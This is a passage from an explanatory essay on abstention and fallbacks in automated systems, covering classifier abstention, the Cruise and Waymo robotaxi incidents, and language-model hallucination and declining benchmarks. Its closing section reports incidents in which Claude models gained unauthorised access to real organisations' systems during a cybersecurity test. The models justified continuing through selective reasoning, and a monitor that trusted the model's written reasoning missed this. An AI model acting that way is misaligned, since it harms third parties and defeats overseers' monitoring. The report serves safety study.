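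To explain the pattern, Jones and colleagues give each answer a margin, m. This is the classifier's confidence if the answer is right, and minus its confidence if the answer is wrong. With a confidence threshold of τ, the classifier answers only if m is at least τ or at most −τ, so its accuracy on the inputs it answers is

P(m ≥ τ) / [P(m ≥ τ) + P(m ≤ −τ)]

Suppose the margins in one group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the mean is 0.5, the classifier gets 69 percent right when it answers everything and 82 percent of the cases it still answers right when τ is 1. If the mean is −0.5, those figures are 31 percent and 18 percent. When margins follow a bell curve, abstention therefore raises accuracy in a group where the classifier is right more than half the time and lowers it in a group where the classifier is usually wrong. Jones and colleagues prove a more general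 version for symmetric distributions of a suitable shape.

They also found a partial remedy: training the classifier to be similarly accurate across groups before it abstains. Abstention then improved accuracy in every group. But this training requires a group label for every example, so someone must already have noticed that chest tubes matter.

### Pulling over with a person underneath

A clinic can revise its referral rules over several months, but a driverless car has to choose its fallback within seconds, based on its own software's interpretation of the scene. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary.

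Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports Exponent's finding that the robotaxi's software had accurately detected, classified and tracked both the pedestrian and the other car. At that stage, then, the software had not missed anything unfamiliar. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* describes what happened next. The woman fell out of view of the lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light, and the car's left wheel ran over her before the car halted. The software then classified the frontal impact as a side collision, so the car tried to clear the lane by pulling over, dragging her underneath for about 20 feet at 7.7 miles per hour. It was already in the lane next to the kerb, but the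 software had its location wrong. The woman was injured and survived.

Pulling over after a minor collision is usually reasonable, since a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another collision. Suppose this risk gives stopping in place an expected harm of 1 unit, while pulling over does no harm if the road is clear and 1,000 units if somebody is under the car. If q is the probability that somebody is there, pulling over has an expected harm of 1,000q, so the car should stay where it is whenever q is above 0.001. The software had just tracked a pedestrian to the front of the car, which by itself might have justified a higher probability.

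But the car based its choice of fallback on the classification, which was wrong. Like programs that share a specification, the normal driving software and the emergency manoeuvre could fail together because they used the same description of events. Exponent's findings count against treating stopping or pulling over as a neutral default. Each is safe only under certain conditions, and the car has to check for those conditions when its information is least reliable.

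A person could hardly have stepped in, because the manoeuvre would take only a few seconds even from a standing start. At 7.7 miles per hour, a car covers 20 feet in less than two seconds. Cruise had a remote assistance team, but according to Fortune (2024), the investigation could not establish exactly what its members saw that evening.

In November 2023 Cruise recalled the software on 950 driverless vehicles. The company's description of the defect, quoted by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American regulator of vehicle safety, says the collision detection subsystem could make the car pull over after some collisions when it should have remained stationary. One example was a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in front of the car. Cruise said that with the update the car would have remained stationary on 2 October. Engineers at Thule also fixed the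 moon problem after it had happened. The change may have a drawback, because a car that stays put after more collisions will sometimes do so in fast traffic.

Learning from an accident also depends on people reporting what happened. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. When Cruise published the investigation, it acknowledged that one of the DMV's reasons was the company's failure to disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning after the accident.

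### Seven thousand dark traffic lights

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, lets its cars ask remote staff to confirm some decisions. On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights along major roads. Waymo's cars were already programmed to treat a junction with a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Sometimes, however, a car requested confirmation first. Waymo explains in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that these requests spiked and created a backlog. Some cars waited so long for a reply that they added to the traffic jams.

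Waymo doesn't give the number of requests or the length of the delays, so these figures are invented and probably far too high. Suppose a very large fleet sends 5,000 requests in an ordinary hour, each for its own reason, such as a double-parked lorry or a strange road sign. If the requests are independent, the hourly total has a standard deviation of about √5,000, or 71. Staff who can answer 6,000 requests an hour then have a margin of 14 standard deviations, so a manager might well conclude that a long queue will never form.

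During a power cut, many cars request help for the same reason. If requests rise to 9,000 an hour and staff can answer only 6,000, the backlog reaches 6,000 after two hours, and a car that asks then waits an hour at the junction. If the power returns at that point and requests drop back to 5,000 an hour, the backlog shrinks by only 1,000 an hour, so clearing it takes another six hours unless cars withdraw requests they no longer need.

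The margin of 14 standard deviations was correct for ordinary days, but it gave no protection in the blackout because it depended on the requests being independent. Hiring enough staff for 9,000 requests an hour would solve the problem in the example, but four in nine of those staff would have nothing to do in an ordinary hour, and a larger blackout could still overwhelm them.

The arithmetic also leaves out how waiting cars affect each other. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar (not the author of the 1985 paper), pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others. Staff may then need to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car separately. He offered several explanations for the jams, which he labelled as speculation. The cars might have lost their wireless connection, or their software might have rejected everything the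 staff recommended. Poor methods of sorting and assigning requests could also have made the delays longer than a staff shortage alone would. Waymo's account describes a backlog, which fits the last explanation best, but it doesn't establish how much of the delay was due to poor sorting and how much to too few staff.

His main concern was what should count as a safe fallback. The industry's standard for driving automation uses the term "minimal risk condition" for the state a car should reach when it can't finish its trip. He has argued for years that the standard should set a minimum for how safe that state must be. At level 4, a car has to reach that state without human help. He thinks a car that pauses in a live traffic lane to wait for an answer, in a way a human driver would not, is arguably level 3.

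As the outage continued, Waymo paused the service, directed its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to depots in waves. It also began sending the cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively", and promised better emergency planning and more training for first responders. Waymo had adopted the confirmation rule in the early days of the service, when it chose to be especially cautious, and the rule had worked in smaller outages.

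This remedy seems sensible. In the example, a third fewer requests would be enough to stop the backlog from growing. News of a power cut comes from outside the car's sensors, as the news about Khrushchev came from outside the radar, and it explains all the dark signals at once. But the remedy relies on Waymo's judgement that most of the confirmations were unnecessary. If remote staff were occasionally catching real mistakes at dark junctions, some of those mistakes will now go uncaught.

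### Closed lanes and hand signals

In the blackout, Waymo's cars asked for help with junctions their software could mostly handle. In 2026, they repeatedly kept going, or set off again, when they should have stopped or turned away.

The most detailed official account of the trouble on freeways is NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted for a recall it decided on in June. In six events in Phoenix in April, cars drove past signs for closed ramps into planned construction zones. According to the filing, the cars did not recognise the signs. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo attributes this to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. A detector for unfamiliar scenes might help with a zone the software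 fails to recognise, but it can't correct a wrong ranking of hazards that the software has already identified.

The June update was meant to improve recognition of construction zones and give them more weight relative to other hazards. It also made a car slow down if the software detected that it might be in one. Slowing down is a useful kind of partial abstention because it doesn't require certainty, though the software must still detect some sign of a construction zone. Waymo resumed freeway trips on 25 June and had updated all its driverless cars by 29 June.

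The problem came back in the autumn. On 5 November three cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). A day later another car tried to pass police who were conducting a traffic break, in which patrol cars with flashing lights weave slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back. Hogan, a journalist, describes meeting a traffic break in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. Hogan had no category for the manoeuvre either, but saw a police car swerving ahead and slowed down out of common sense. Smith thought in 1985 that programs lacked this common sense.

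The California DMV changed Waymo's permit on 11 November to keep its driverless cars off the state's freeways, citing "an imminent hazard to public safety". Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo then stopped freeway trips in all its other markets. On 19 November, Waymo filed two more recalls, one of which concerns closed freeway lanes. In that filing, Waymo reported eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from them and was still working on a remedy.

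The other recall concerns cars that stopped for a police officer's hand signals but then moved again. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that it followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer who was then temporarily obstructed. Waymo had finished updating the software for this problem on 6 November.

News reports give different vehicle counts. The June recall covered 3,871 vehicles, all with the fifth-generation driving system and able to use freeways without a driver. The November recalls each appear to cover the whole driverless fleet of 4,488, which includes the sixth generation. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* notes a report that also gives 3,871 for November, probably a carryover from June. A third number, 2,895, comes from a separate NHTSA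 inquiry about school buses.

The published descriptions of the November incidents show where the cars went but little about what the software had recognised. It may have missed the closed lanes altogether, as it missed the ramp signs in Phoenix, or it may have detected the cones and given something else priority. It is also unclear what the software recognised during the traffic break. A car that tries to pass a patrol car has presumably detected a vehicle, but it may not have identified what the police were doing.

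Other recalls involve situations that the software did detect. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes cars that, on faster roads, might slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane they possibly couldn't cross. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped or were stopping for a school bus, then moved off while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. In both of these recalls and the hand-signal recall, the car began an appropriate response that was too weak or ended too soon, so a better novelty detector would probably have made little difference.

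In both the hand-signal collision and the Cruise accident, the software responded correctly to a person or tracked one accurately, then failed after that person disappeared from view. Human drivers assume that an officer behind a passing van is still there. The reports don't establish how Waymo's software represented the hidden officer, but if it treated the end of the visible signal as the end of the instruction, setting off again was consistent with its description of the junction.

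Recalls are the kind of feedback that Smith allowed for, but the school-bus case shows how hard it can be to tell whether a revision has worked. Waymo had its corrected software on every car by 17 November 2025. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that most of the known incidents happened after that date, and NHTSA opened its inquiry a year later to find out why. The update did not end the problem, but the count alone doesn't prove that it failed, because the cars drove for a whole year afterwards.

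### Asking too often and too seldom

When a car is uncertain, the threshold for requesting confirmation can trade delays against entries into closed lanes. Requesting confirmation more readily would have lengthened the queue in the December blackout, while requesting it less readily might send more cars into closed lanes. A dark signal is like the smudged character that Chow's rule sends to a person for inspection. A closure that the software doesn't recognise is more like the 20-gram coin, which the rule accepts with great confidence. No threshold will make a car request confirmation about a lane that its software has classified as open. Waymo can therefore reduce confirmations at dark signals without necessarily making the freeway problem worse, and the published accounts don't connect the two.

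Waymo has a serious argument that its cars are safe overall. It says they have far fewer crashes that cause injuries than statistically comparable human drivers. Rivers cites its figure of 95 percent fewer serious crashes. By the time of the blackout, its cars had driven more than 100 million miles without a human driver. If these comparisons are sound, a few dozen incidents without injuries are minor compared with the crashes the cars have avoided.

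An average can still hide a bad rate in rare conditions, as with the average hit rates of conformal prediction. Suppose human drivers have 100 serious crashes over some distance, and Waymo's cars have 5 over the same distance. If closures and similar situations make up 1 percent of that distance, human drivers would have about one crash there. The cars could have three there, triple the human rate, and two everywhere else, and their total would still be 95 percent lower. Nothing in the filings suggests that this is happening, and Waymo reports no collisions in the closed lanes. But the overall figure doesn't rule it out, and road workers' safety depends on the rate in closed lanes.

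The average also matters for judging the freeway suspension, because taking cars off the freeway is another abstention with its own risks. If the 95 percent figure held on freeways, a passenger who switched to a car with a human driver would face 20 times the rate of serious crashes per mile. The suspension could then cause more injuries than it prevented, even though the danger to construction workers is real. That depends on how often the cars would enter closed lanes, how often that would hurt somebody, and how many passengers drive themselves instead of taking slower streets or staying at home.

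## Language models that guess or decline

A language model can abstain by writing "I don't know", whereas a robotaxi that abstains has to stop somewhere. Defining which questions the model should decline is harder. Most of the detectors described so far compare an input with the training data, but a language model's training data includes encyclopedias, news, books, blogs, scientific papers and online discussions, so almost any question in ordinary English resembles something in it.

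### Familiar questions with missing answers

A question about Albert Einstein's birthday and the same question about a retired dentist differ only in the name, so a detector for unusual text would probably not flag the second one. But the training data contain Einstein's birthday many times and the dentist's perhaps never. A language model may still answer the question about the dentist with a date, because a date usually follows such a question. Researchers call a plausible but false statement like this a hallucination.

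In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe asking DeepSeek-V3, a freely available language model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and telling it to answer only if it knew. The model gave a different date on each of three attempts, and none was in the autumn, when his birthday falls.

Researchers have therefore largely replaced "outside the training data" with more specific reasons for declining. The training data may not contain the fact, or nobody may know it. The question may have a false premise, such as that Napoleon conquered Australia, or it may leave out something the answer depends on. A question can have any of these problems without being worded unusually. Distribution shift in the older sense can still cause errors. Kalai and colleagues suggest the example of asking whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier, since that wording may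 be rare in the training data.

A theoretical framework that Kalai and Santosh Vempala published in 2024 defines a fact as any statement that the source of the training documents can produce. As *Innovation* (2026) explains, this definition involves no notion of truth, so a language model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates exactly when it produces a statement that Wikipedia doesn't contain. The dentist's real birthday would then be a hallucination, and a mistake in Wikipedia would be a fact. The definition is useful for proving theorems, but it compares one body of text with another, which Smith called relative consistency.

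### Why training produces guesses

The 2025 paper divides plausible statements into valid ones and errors, and assumes that the training data contain only valid ones. Even then, Kalai and colleagues prove, the first stage of training tends to produce errors. This stage, pretraining, fits a probability distribution to text. The result can double as a classifier, which calls a statement valid if its probability is above a certain threshold. Suppose we test this classifier on a mixture of half valid statements and half random errors. Then

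error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − V/E − δ

The error rate is the share of the language model's generated statements that are false. V/E is the number of valid statements divided by the number of plausible errors, which is tiny for birthdays because each person has 364 wrong dates. The term δ measures miscalibration as the difference between how often the language model generates statements above the threshold and how often the training source does. Pretraining tends to make δ small. When V/E and δ are both small and the classifier misclassifies 20 percent of the mixture, at least about 40 percent of the generated statements are false.

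Another estimate, based on an idea of Alan Turing's, uses the proportion of facts that appear only once. If a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 15 of them are each the only one of their species on the list, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 15 percent. Similarly, if 20 percent of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a language model that has only been pretrained should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. The proof assumes that the questions come from the same source as the training data, so even a perfect detector of distribution shift would not flag them.

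Hallucination is not inevitable, however. A program that answered a fixed list of questions and said "I don't know" to all others would never hallucinate, though it would be badly calibrated in the sense above. Later stages of training could move a language model partway toward this behavior, so Kalai and colleagues also had to explain why language models still guess.

### A wrong answer that costs three points

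Their explanation is that tests reward guessing. If a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know", an answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of p. Even a birthday guessed at random, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, has a higher expected score than "I don't know". This scoring corresponds to Chow's rule with d set to 1. Of ten influential tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". On the tenth, a refusal may score lower than an answer containing factual errors. Developers use such scores to choose between training methods, so the tests can affect how language models behave.

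*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the final version of the paper, compares two of OpenAI's language models on SimpleQA, a collection of 4,326 short factual questions. The last three columns of the table below show the points per 100 questions if a wrong answer loses 0, 1 or 3 points.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Cost 0 | Cost 1 | Cost 3 |
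|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 20.6 | −56.2 | −209.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 16.0 | −4.8 | −46.4 |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini does better, although it gives nearly four times as many wrong answers.

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to state a confidence threshold t in the question and subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then

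p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. At a threshold of 75 percent, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points, and the expected score is 4p − 3. An answer with an 80 percent chance of being right gains 0.2 points on average, and one with a 70 percent chance loses 0.2. At exactly 75 percent, answering and declining are equally good. (The 2025 version prints a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

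Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, and this one is equivalent to setting Chow's d to 0.25. Telling the language model the penalty is less common, and it allows the model to guess in a quiz and decline where mistakes are serious. When instructed to make a best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8 percent right and o4-mini 20.2 percent, so GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy in the table came from declining more often, not from being less able to answer correctly.

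Someone still has to choose the threshold. Kalai and colleagues accept that users rarely state one and that the right penalty depends on the situation, since a made-up acronym does less harm than a made-up elevator weight limit. Their definition of an error also has the same weakness as Smith's refrigerator contract. It covers only the question and the response, so if someone asks about phones and means landlines, an answer about mobile phones may contain no false statement and still be wrong for that person.

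### Confidence on unfamiliar questions

The scoring rule helps only if a language model's confidence matches its accuracy. A model that is right 60 percent of the time when its confidence is 80 percent will answer at the 75 percent threshold and lose an average of 0.6 points per question.

Confidence that matches accuracy on average isn't enough either. Suppose a language model answers 100 questions with 80 percent confidence. It gets 72 of the 80 questions on familiar topics right, but only 8 of the 20 on unfamiliar topics, so it is right 80 percent of the time overall. If a right answer gains 1 point and a wrong answer loses 3, the model gains 48 points on the familiar questions and loses 28 on the unfamiliar ones. If the next 100 questions are all on unfamiliar topics and its accuracy on them stays the same, it will lose 140 points while still being 80 percent confident.

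Language models are overconfident even on ordinary factual questions. In February 2026 Kalai and colleagues gave SimpleQA to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, stating the scoring rule each time. All four models declined more often as the penalty for a wrong answer rose, but not often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9 their scores were negative, so each would have done better by declining every question, which scores zero.

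Developers could try to correct the confidence afterwards, but Ovadia and colleagues found that a correction fitted to familiar data failed when image classifiers were given strongly distorted images. The experiment did not test language models that answer questions, though they probably have the same problem.

### Reasoning about questions that have no answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on a much wider range of reasons for declining. Its 20 datasets contain more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, along with answerable ones. Some of the unanswerable questions have no known answer, a false premise or an answer that depends on personal opinion. Others concern events after the training data end, leave out necessary details or don't make clear what the user wants. In one example, a vet has prescribed a dog 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram,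 and the owner asks how much to give without mentioning the dog's weight.

The mathematics and science problems came from three existing tests, with everything before the final question deleted. A problem such as "A shop had 12 apples and sold 5. How many are left?" would become "How many are left?" A response counted as an abstention if it declined, expressed uncertainty or pointed out what was missing. Another language model marked the responses, and its marks matched human marks on 88 percent of a sample.

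The main measure was the share of unanswerable questions on which a language model abstained. This ranged from nearly all, on a set of questions with no known answer, to almost none, on a medical dataset. Model size made hardly any difference. Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters abstained about as well as the version with 8 billion.

Surprisingly, Kirichenko and colleagues found that language models abstained less after being trained to reason, that is, to write out intermediate steps before they answer. They compared two of these reasoning models with the ordinary language models each was built from, which isolates the effect of the extra training. Abstention fell by 24 percent on average, and it fell even in mathematics and science, the subjects that such training concentrates on. The reasoning models often invented details that were missing from the questions. Allowing one of them to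 reason for up to 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of 512 made it more accurate, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse.

Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the reward is the cause. This kind of training rewards right answers to problems that have one, so it creates the same incentive as the tests that Kalai and colleagues criticised. Evidence from Tülu 3 supports this. Its developers released a version from each stage of training, and abstention got worse after the stage that rewards checkable answers. The explanation is plausible, although the main comparison involved only two pairs of language models. Giving OpenAI's o1 more reasoning effort had mixed effects.

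The written reasoning often included doubts that the final answer left out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem is solvable but then fail to decline the unsolvable ones. If so, much of the failure happens after the model has detected that a problem is unsolvable. Instructions describing when not to answer increased abstention without causing many unnecessary refusals.

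Questions about recent events come closest to the gap that Smith described, because the world has changed since the training data were collected. On one dataset of this kind, language models that were more accurate on answerable questions tended to abstain less on the outdated ones.

### How often newer language models guess

AbstentionBench tested language models from 2024 and early 2025. For newer ones there are results from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge run by the firm Artificial Analysis, though it doesn't cover most of the other reasons for declining. The firm reports a "hallucination rate", which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as

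wrong / (wrong + partly right + declined)

Because this formula leaves out correct answers, a language model can have a much lower hallucination rate than another and still give slightly less reliable answers. Suppose one model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and 10 wrongly, and declines 10. Its hallucination rate is 10 in 20, or 50 percent. A second answers 40 correctly and 6 wrongly, and declines 54, so its rate is 6 in 60, or 10 percent. But the selective risk, the error rate among the questions answered, is 11 percent for the first (10 in 90) and 13 percent for the second (6 in 46).

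The lowest rates that Artificial Analysis lists are 4 percent, for Google's Gemini 4 Argon at high reasoning effort and Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 answers the most questions correctly, 79 percent, and has the highest net score, 67, which is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. It must therefore get about 12 percent of the questions wrong. Its rate is that 12 percent divided by the 21 percent it doesn't answer correctly, or roughly 57 percent.

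Differences in knowledge do not explain a spread this wide. In the original paper, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), GPT-5 and Grok 4 both answered 39 percent of the questions correctly, but GPT-5's rate was 81 percent and Grok 4's was 64 percent. An earlier version of Artificial Analysis's results page listed the lowest rate, 1 percent, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small language model.

Google's language models came to guess much less within a year. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, Gemini 3 Pro led the test in November 2025 with a net score of 13, and its accuracy was 14 points above Grok 4's. So it got about 53 percent right and 40 percent wrong, a hallucination rate of roughly 85 percent. Gemini 4 Argon's rate is 4 percent. Artificial Analysis has since removed some questions that had become too easy, but this could hardly account for such a large drop. Declining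 therefore looks like a habit that a language model may or may not learn in training, largely regardless of how much it knows.

A language model that declines obscure factual questions may still answer other kinds of question it should decline, such as those with a false premise. In AbstentionBench, no language model was consistently the best across all the datasets.

A low rate is not always better, either. An imaginary language model that answers half the questions correctly and guesses wrongly on 4 percent of the rest, or 2 percent of the total, would have a net score of 48, well below Fable 5.2's 67. If each wrong answer subtracted 3 points instead of 1, Fable 5.2 would score 43 and the imaginary model 44. Fable 5.2 might decline more often, though, if the question stated the higher penalty.

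### Asking the same question twice

DeepSeek-V3's three different birthdays suggest that asking a question twice can reveal a guess. In the version Kalai and colleagues tested, a language model answers a question twice, independently, and then judges whether the answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and otherwise it declines. Two random birthdays would agree only once in 365 tries. But if a language model produces the same wrong date 90 percent of the time, both answers will be that date in 81 percent of tries, and the model will give it instead of declining.

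They tried this on SimpleQA without stating a penalty. The table shows the percentages of questions answered correctly and incorrectly; the incorrect percentages were calculated from the published scores.

| | Right, one answer | Right, with check | Wrong, one answer | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 61 | 28 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 42 | 44 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 36 | 47 | 15 |
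| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 34 | 30 | 20 |

For the first three language models, the check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers but also some right ones, which would lower the models' rank on a test of accuracy. It removed only a third of the wrong answers from Claude Opus 4.5, which had already declined about a third of the questions, perhaps including many on which its answers would have varied. Between 13 and 37 percent of the answers that passed the check were still wrong. A language model can repeat its own mistake, just as the members of an ensemble can share one.

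This method doesn't have to be fitted to labelled examples, which helps under distribution shift because there is no fitted detector to go out of date. But it assumes that a language model's answers vary when it lacks the information it needs. If the model always assumed a 10 kg dog, it would always answer 50 mg, and the check would accept the dose. SimpleQA contains short factual questions, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens when a question has missing details or a false premise.

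Detectors that read a network's internal activity may do worse on unfamiliar kinds of claim, because people usually fit them to labelled examples. The one that Gorbett and colleagues trained to find shared false beliefs, for example, did much worse on new kinds of claim. The experiments on these detectors and on repeated answers measured different things, so they don't establish which method is better. Using repeated answers is perhaps safer when the questions are likely to change and the main danger is a missing fact.

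### Real systems mistaken for a simulation

A program sometimes continues despite clear evidence that its description of the situation is false. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) investigates four such incidents involving Anthropic's Claude language models. The instructions for a cybersecurity test described Claude's environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected, and Claude gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

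This is the reverse of the 1979 incident Smith describes, in which a training tape made a simulated attack look real. In his terms, the instructions were the model, and the model was wrong. Claude had plenty of information that would have exposed the mistake, while the radar receiver at Thule had none.

Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026), described the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which Claude had apparently mistaken real targets for part of the simulation. In September, Anthropic revised this account and said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude wrote. It now attributes the incidents to recklessness and "biased reasoning", meaning that Claude interpreted evidence selectively, in ways that justified continuing with the task.

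The evidence is strongest for Claude Mythos 5, which repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated. Investigators showed separate copies of it the same outputs one at a time, without the preceding context. The copies were much more likely to interpret the outputs as signs of a real system, so Mythos 5 could evidently read the evidence correctly. When the investigators reran parts of the incident with clearer signs that the system was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often, but its actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Describing the situation more accurately would not have been enough to stop it, because its actions depended so little on how it described the situation.

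An internal research model spent a long time testing whether its internet connection was real, and wrongly concluded that it was using a replica of the entire internet. When it realised its mistake, it stopped immediately. This may have been luck, since it carried on in most reruns.

Claude Opus 4.7 correctly identified its target as a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, partly because it shared a name with the fictional target. When investigators added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. A detector that only distinguished real systems from simulated ones would not have helped, because Opus 4.7 had already made that distinction correctly.

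Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught the incidents. One monitor that reads Claude's written reasoning would have missed Mythos 5's behaviour, because it accepted the reasoning's claim that the environment was simulated. Like the emergency manoeuvre in the Cruise accident, it relied on a description of events that came from the system it was supposed to make safer. Newer monitors that can block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have occurred if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. Cutting them off would have changed the world to match the description, as the banks did for Chow's character reader.

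In simulated versions of the incidents, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80 percent of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 about 30 percent. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident, the two newer language models took harmful actions only after stating that their environment was simulated, which this time was true. Anthropic is therefore cautious about applying the results to real systems. Smith's objection to simulations applies especially directly here, since the correct judgment in such a test is that the surroundings are not real.
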